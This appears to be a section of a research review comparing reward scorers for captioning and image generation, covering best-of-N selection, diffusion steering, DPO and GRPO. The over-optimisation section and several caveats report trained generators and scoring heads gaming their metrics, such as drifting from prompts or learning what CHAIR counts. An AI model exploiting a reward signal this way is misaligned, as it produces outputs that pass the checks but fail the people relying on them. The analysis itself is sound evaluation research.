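### Retraining on the generator's own errors

The perturbation pairs contain errors that an editing program introduced, whereas best-of-N selection requires a scorer to recognise errors that the generator makes. Li and colleagues therefore built new pairs from the generators' own candidates:

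1. The generator writes 16 candidates for a prompt.
2. An automatic checker labels each one, using the known answer for questions and CHAIR for captions.
3. The researchers pair correct candidates with incorrect ones for the same prompt, and train the head to score the correct ones higher.

This produced 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from MathVista and MMMU. The retrained 2B head selected better captions in all four tests:

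| CHAIRs (lower is better) | Greedy | 8B perturbation head | Retrained 2B head | Retrained without the second prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt set, 2B captions | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | – |
| First prompt set, 8B captions | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | – |
| Second prompt set, 2B captions | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| Second prompt set, 8B captions | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 35.8% |

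The retrained head lowered CHAIRs by an average of 5.1 points compared with greedy decoding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), but this average includes prompts whose candidates had supplied training pairs. In a fairer test, a head trained without the second prompt set still lowered CHAIRs on that set by 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9). With training pairs from that set, the reduction was 6.3 points, so roughly a third of that reduction depended on training on those candidates.

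CHAIR supplied both the labels and the final measure, so the head may partly have learned what CHAIR counts. A vague caption that names few objects can score well on CHAIR, as can one that gets colours or actions wrong. The captions mentioned fewer absent COCO objects, but this doesn't establish that they became more accurate overall or stayed as informative. The head is still useful because, unlike CHAIR, it can score a new picture without object labels.

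Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% with the perturbation-trained head to 61.5% with the retrained head that replaced it. On the hallucination pairs, it fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though the retrained head was better at avoiding hallucinated captions. The benchmark pairs contain other models' responses, often with errors like those in the edited captions, while the new pairs contain the two generators' mistakes.

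Starting from the perturbation-trained head may avoid the loss on the benchmark. On the 4B backbone, a fresh head trained on 2,400 checked pairs scored 61.6% on VL-RewardBench, while one that started from the perturbation-trained head scored 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% from perturbations alone. On the 2B backbone, the starting point made almost no difference. On questions, the new head selected about as well as the 8B perturbation head, so retraining brought no clear gain there.

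### Selecting generated images

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen-Image, a model that generates images. They used prompts in the style of GenEval, a benchmark that asks for specific objects, numbers, colours and positions. An object detector checked whether each picture met the request. On 160 difficult prompts that they had kept out of training, a random choice among 12 images passed the check 76.5% of the time:

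| Selector | Difference from random choice |
|---|---|
| 2B head trained on captions | −6.5 points |
| Heads trained on images from edited prompts | +2.5 points |
| CLIP | +3.0 points |
| 8B head trained on checked images | +5.4 points |
| Perfect selector | +19.1 points |

The 8B head learned from 3,000 pairs of images that had passed or failed the check. Its gain over random choice has a confidence interval of 0.5 to 10.3 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Its lead over CLIP is 2.4 points, or about four prompts. Here too the same checker supplied both the labels and the final measure, so the head may have learned to choose images that the detector reads easily.

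The caption-trained head did significantly worse than random choice. Anyone using a head to select images should therefore test it on images first, even if it performs well on text.

Su and colleagues compared scorers on larger sets of images, using GenEval itself. Their 2B scorer had trained on CrossPairs, which match one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt. The table shows how often the selected image met the request for two generators, SD-Turbo and FLUX.1-Schnell:

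| Scorer | SD-Turbo, best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 50 | FLUX, best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| HPSv3 | 53.7% | 58.4% | 62.4% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 54.8% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Scorer with CrossPairs | 55.4% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 75.2% | 78.1% |

The paper summarises this as an average gain of 4.0%, which is the lead over the average rival scorer, not the improvement over images without selection. With 50 candidates, the lead over the best rival was 2.1 points on SD-Turbo and 2.4 on FLUX.

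More candidates also made the differences between scorers clearer. With four candidates, the lead was within sampling noise. With FLUX, HPSv2 gained almost nothing when the number of candidates rose from 16 to 50, while the scorer with CrossPairs gained another 2.9 points. A scorer's result at a small N may therefore be a poor predictor of its result at a large N.

UnifiedReward is an open VLM trained to write a rating, so it works as a judge. When Su and colleagues scored single images with it, it could return only whole numbers, so several of the 50 images could tie for the highest rating, which seldom happens with heads. On FLUX, its result varied with a standard deviation of 1.0 point depending on which tied image was chosen.

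### Guiding an image as it forms

Selection can also begin before an image is finished, because a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Zhou and colleagues used Feynman–Kac steering, which develops several images in parallel, scores them at intermediate stages, and continues mainly from those with higher scores. They ran four images at a time and used LLaVA-Reward, the model with LoRA adapters described earlier, as the scorer.

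| Scorer that guides the images | GenEval, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | GenEval, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 56.3% |
| CLIP-based scorer | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| ImageReward | 61.3% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-Reward | 62.2% | 64.5% |

With Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy rose most on matching attributes to the right objects, from 16.5% to 37.5%. Accuracy on object positions rose only from 10.3% to 10.8%. If the generator rarely puts objects in the right places, a scorer has few good images to continue from.

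LLaVA-Reward's lead over ImageReward is less than two points in both tests. Zhou and colleagues also found that a scorer tends to give higher scores to images it guided, even when both scorers were trained on ImageReward's human preference data. On the GenEval prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average ImageReward score was 1.18 with guidance by ImageReward and 0.98 with guidance by LLaVA-Reward. The average LLaVA-Reward score was 0.08 with guidance by ImageReward and 0.23 with guidance by LLaVA-Reward. Evaluating the finished images therefore requires a measure that was not used to select them.

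### Training a generator on selected pairs

Selection has to generate N candidates every time. Training could make the improvement permanent, so Li and colleagues trained the 2B generator on pairs of its own outputs, using direct preference optimisation. They compared three ways of deciding which output in a pair to prefer:

| Preferred output | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
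| No training | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Chosen at random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |
| Higher score from the 8B head | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Correct according to the checker | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |

These captions came from a new run with a limit of 512 tokens, so the rates are not comparable with those above. Training on the head's pairs gave the lowest CHAIRs, but it also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances to invent an object. Training on the checker's pairs gave the lowest CHAIRi, which accounts for the number of mentions.

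Training on random pairs produced more than half of the head's reduction in CHAIRs, although the labels on those pairs contained no information about quality. The remaining difference of 2.2 points is about one standard error with 500 captions, so there is no clear evidence that the head chose better training pairs than chance. Training changed the generator only slightly, so a longer run might show a difference. Accuracy on MathVista and MMMU did not change significantly with any of the three sets.

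Training Qwen-Image on its own selected images gave a similar result. Li and colleagues tried seven variants, and none clearly improved on the original generator. The difference between training on selected images and training on random ones was always under two points.

### Reinforcement learning with joint and separate scores

Yang and colleagues obtained clearer gains by using scores throughout training. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the generator write several responses to each prompt, then makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect, because the average shifts by the same amount.

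They trained Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts with four responses each, using either their joint scorer, which reads all the responses together, or a scorer that reads each response separately:

| Generator | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Trained with separate scores | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Trained with joint scores | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |

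The joint scorer's reward on validation prompts rose steadily, while the separate scorer's stayed roughly flat. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the joint scorer comparing the responses directly. But the separate scorer may simply have been worse, since separate scoring on this backbone was almost 11 points less accurate in the benchmark comparison described earlier. The two methods were much closer in accuracy with Qwen3-VL-4B, so repeating the training with those scorers would better test Yang and colleagues' explanation.

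The joint scorer's training data also included preferences from WildVision, which may have helped on that benchmark. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because there were gains on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal too.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising a score so far that the outputs get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Su and colleagues provide a likely example. They trained one scorer on ordinary preference pairs and another on the same pairs plus CrossPairs. The two predicted human preferences equally well. They also performed similarly when used to select outputs, with the second usually slightly ahead.

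The difference became large when the researchers used the scores to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They took training prompts from Pick-a-Pic and generated eight images for each. With the CrossPairs scorer, GenEval accuracy rose steadily to 61.5% after 50 iterations. With the scorer without CrossPairs, it fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. On a second generator, SANA, accuracy reached about 56% with the CrossPairs scorer and again did not improve with the other.

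The failed run, which trained without CrossPairs, apparently made the pictures less faithful to the prompt but not noticeably less attractive. An automatic aesthetic predictor gave both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium an average of 6.42. The loss of faithfulness did not show up in preference accuracy or the aesthetic score. A complete demonstration of over-optimisation would also show the scorer's own reward rising as GenEval accuracy fell.

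A generator trained on HPSv3 made the same kind of error. Asked for a two-dimensional vector logo on a white background, it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Su and colleagues observed that it tended towards conventionally attractive, realistic faces whatever the prompt requested. This evidence comes from individual pictures, so it does not show how often the error occurs.

Across both generators, training with the CrossPairs scorer beat training with rival scorers by an average of 5.5% on GenEval. GenEval tests the skills that CrossPairs target, so this gap may overstate the scorer's general advantage. The CrossPairs scorer also gave the best average on T2I-CompBench, another test of complex prompts. Its lead there was largest on positions and numbers, and it was about level with the strongest rivals on colour.

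### A proprietary judge as the reward

None of these four papers trains a generator against a proprietary judge, so they do not show whether a head or a judge gives the better training signal. Cost alone would not rule out a judge. Rating four responses to each of 50,000 prompts once would take 200,000 calls, which would cost about $1,000 with GPT-6 Sol or $50 with GPT-6 Luna at the prices and token counts assumed earlier.

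Coarse ratings could be a bigger obstacle. If a judge gives all four responses to a prompt the same rating, GRPO assigns each an advantage of zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal. Comparing the responses in pairs, in both orders, would separate some of them but would take 12 calls per prompt instead of four. A fair experiment would train the same generator with each kind of scorer for the same number of steps, then have people compare the outputs without knowing which scorer was used.
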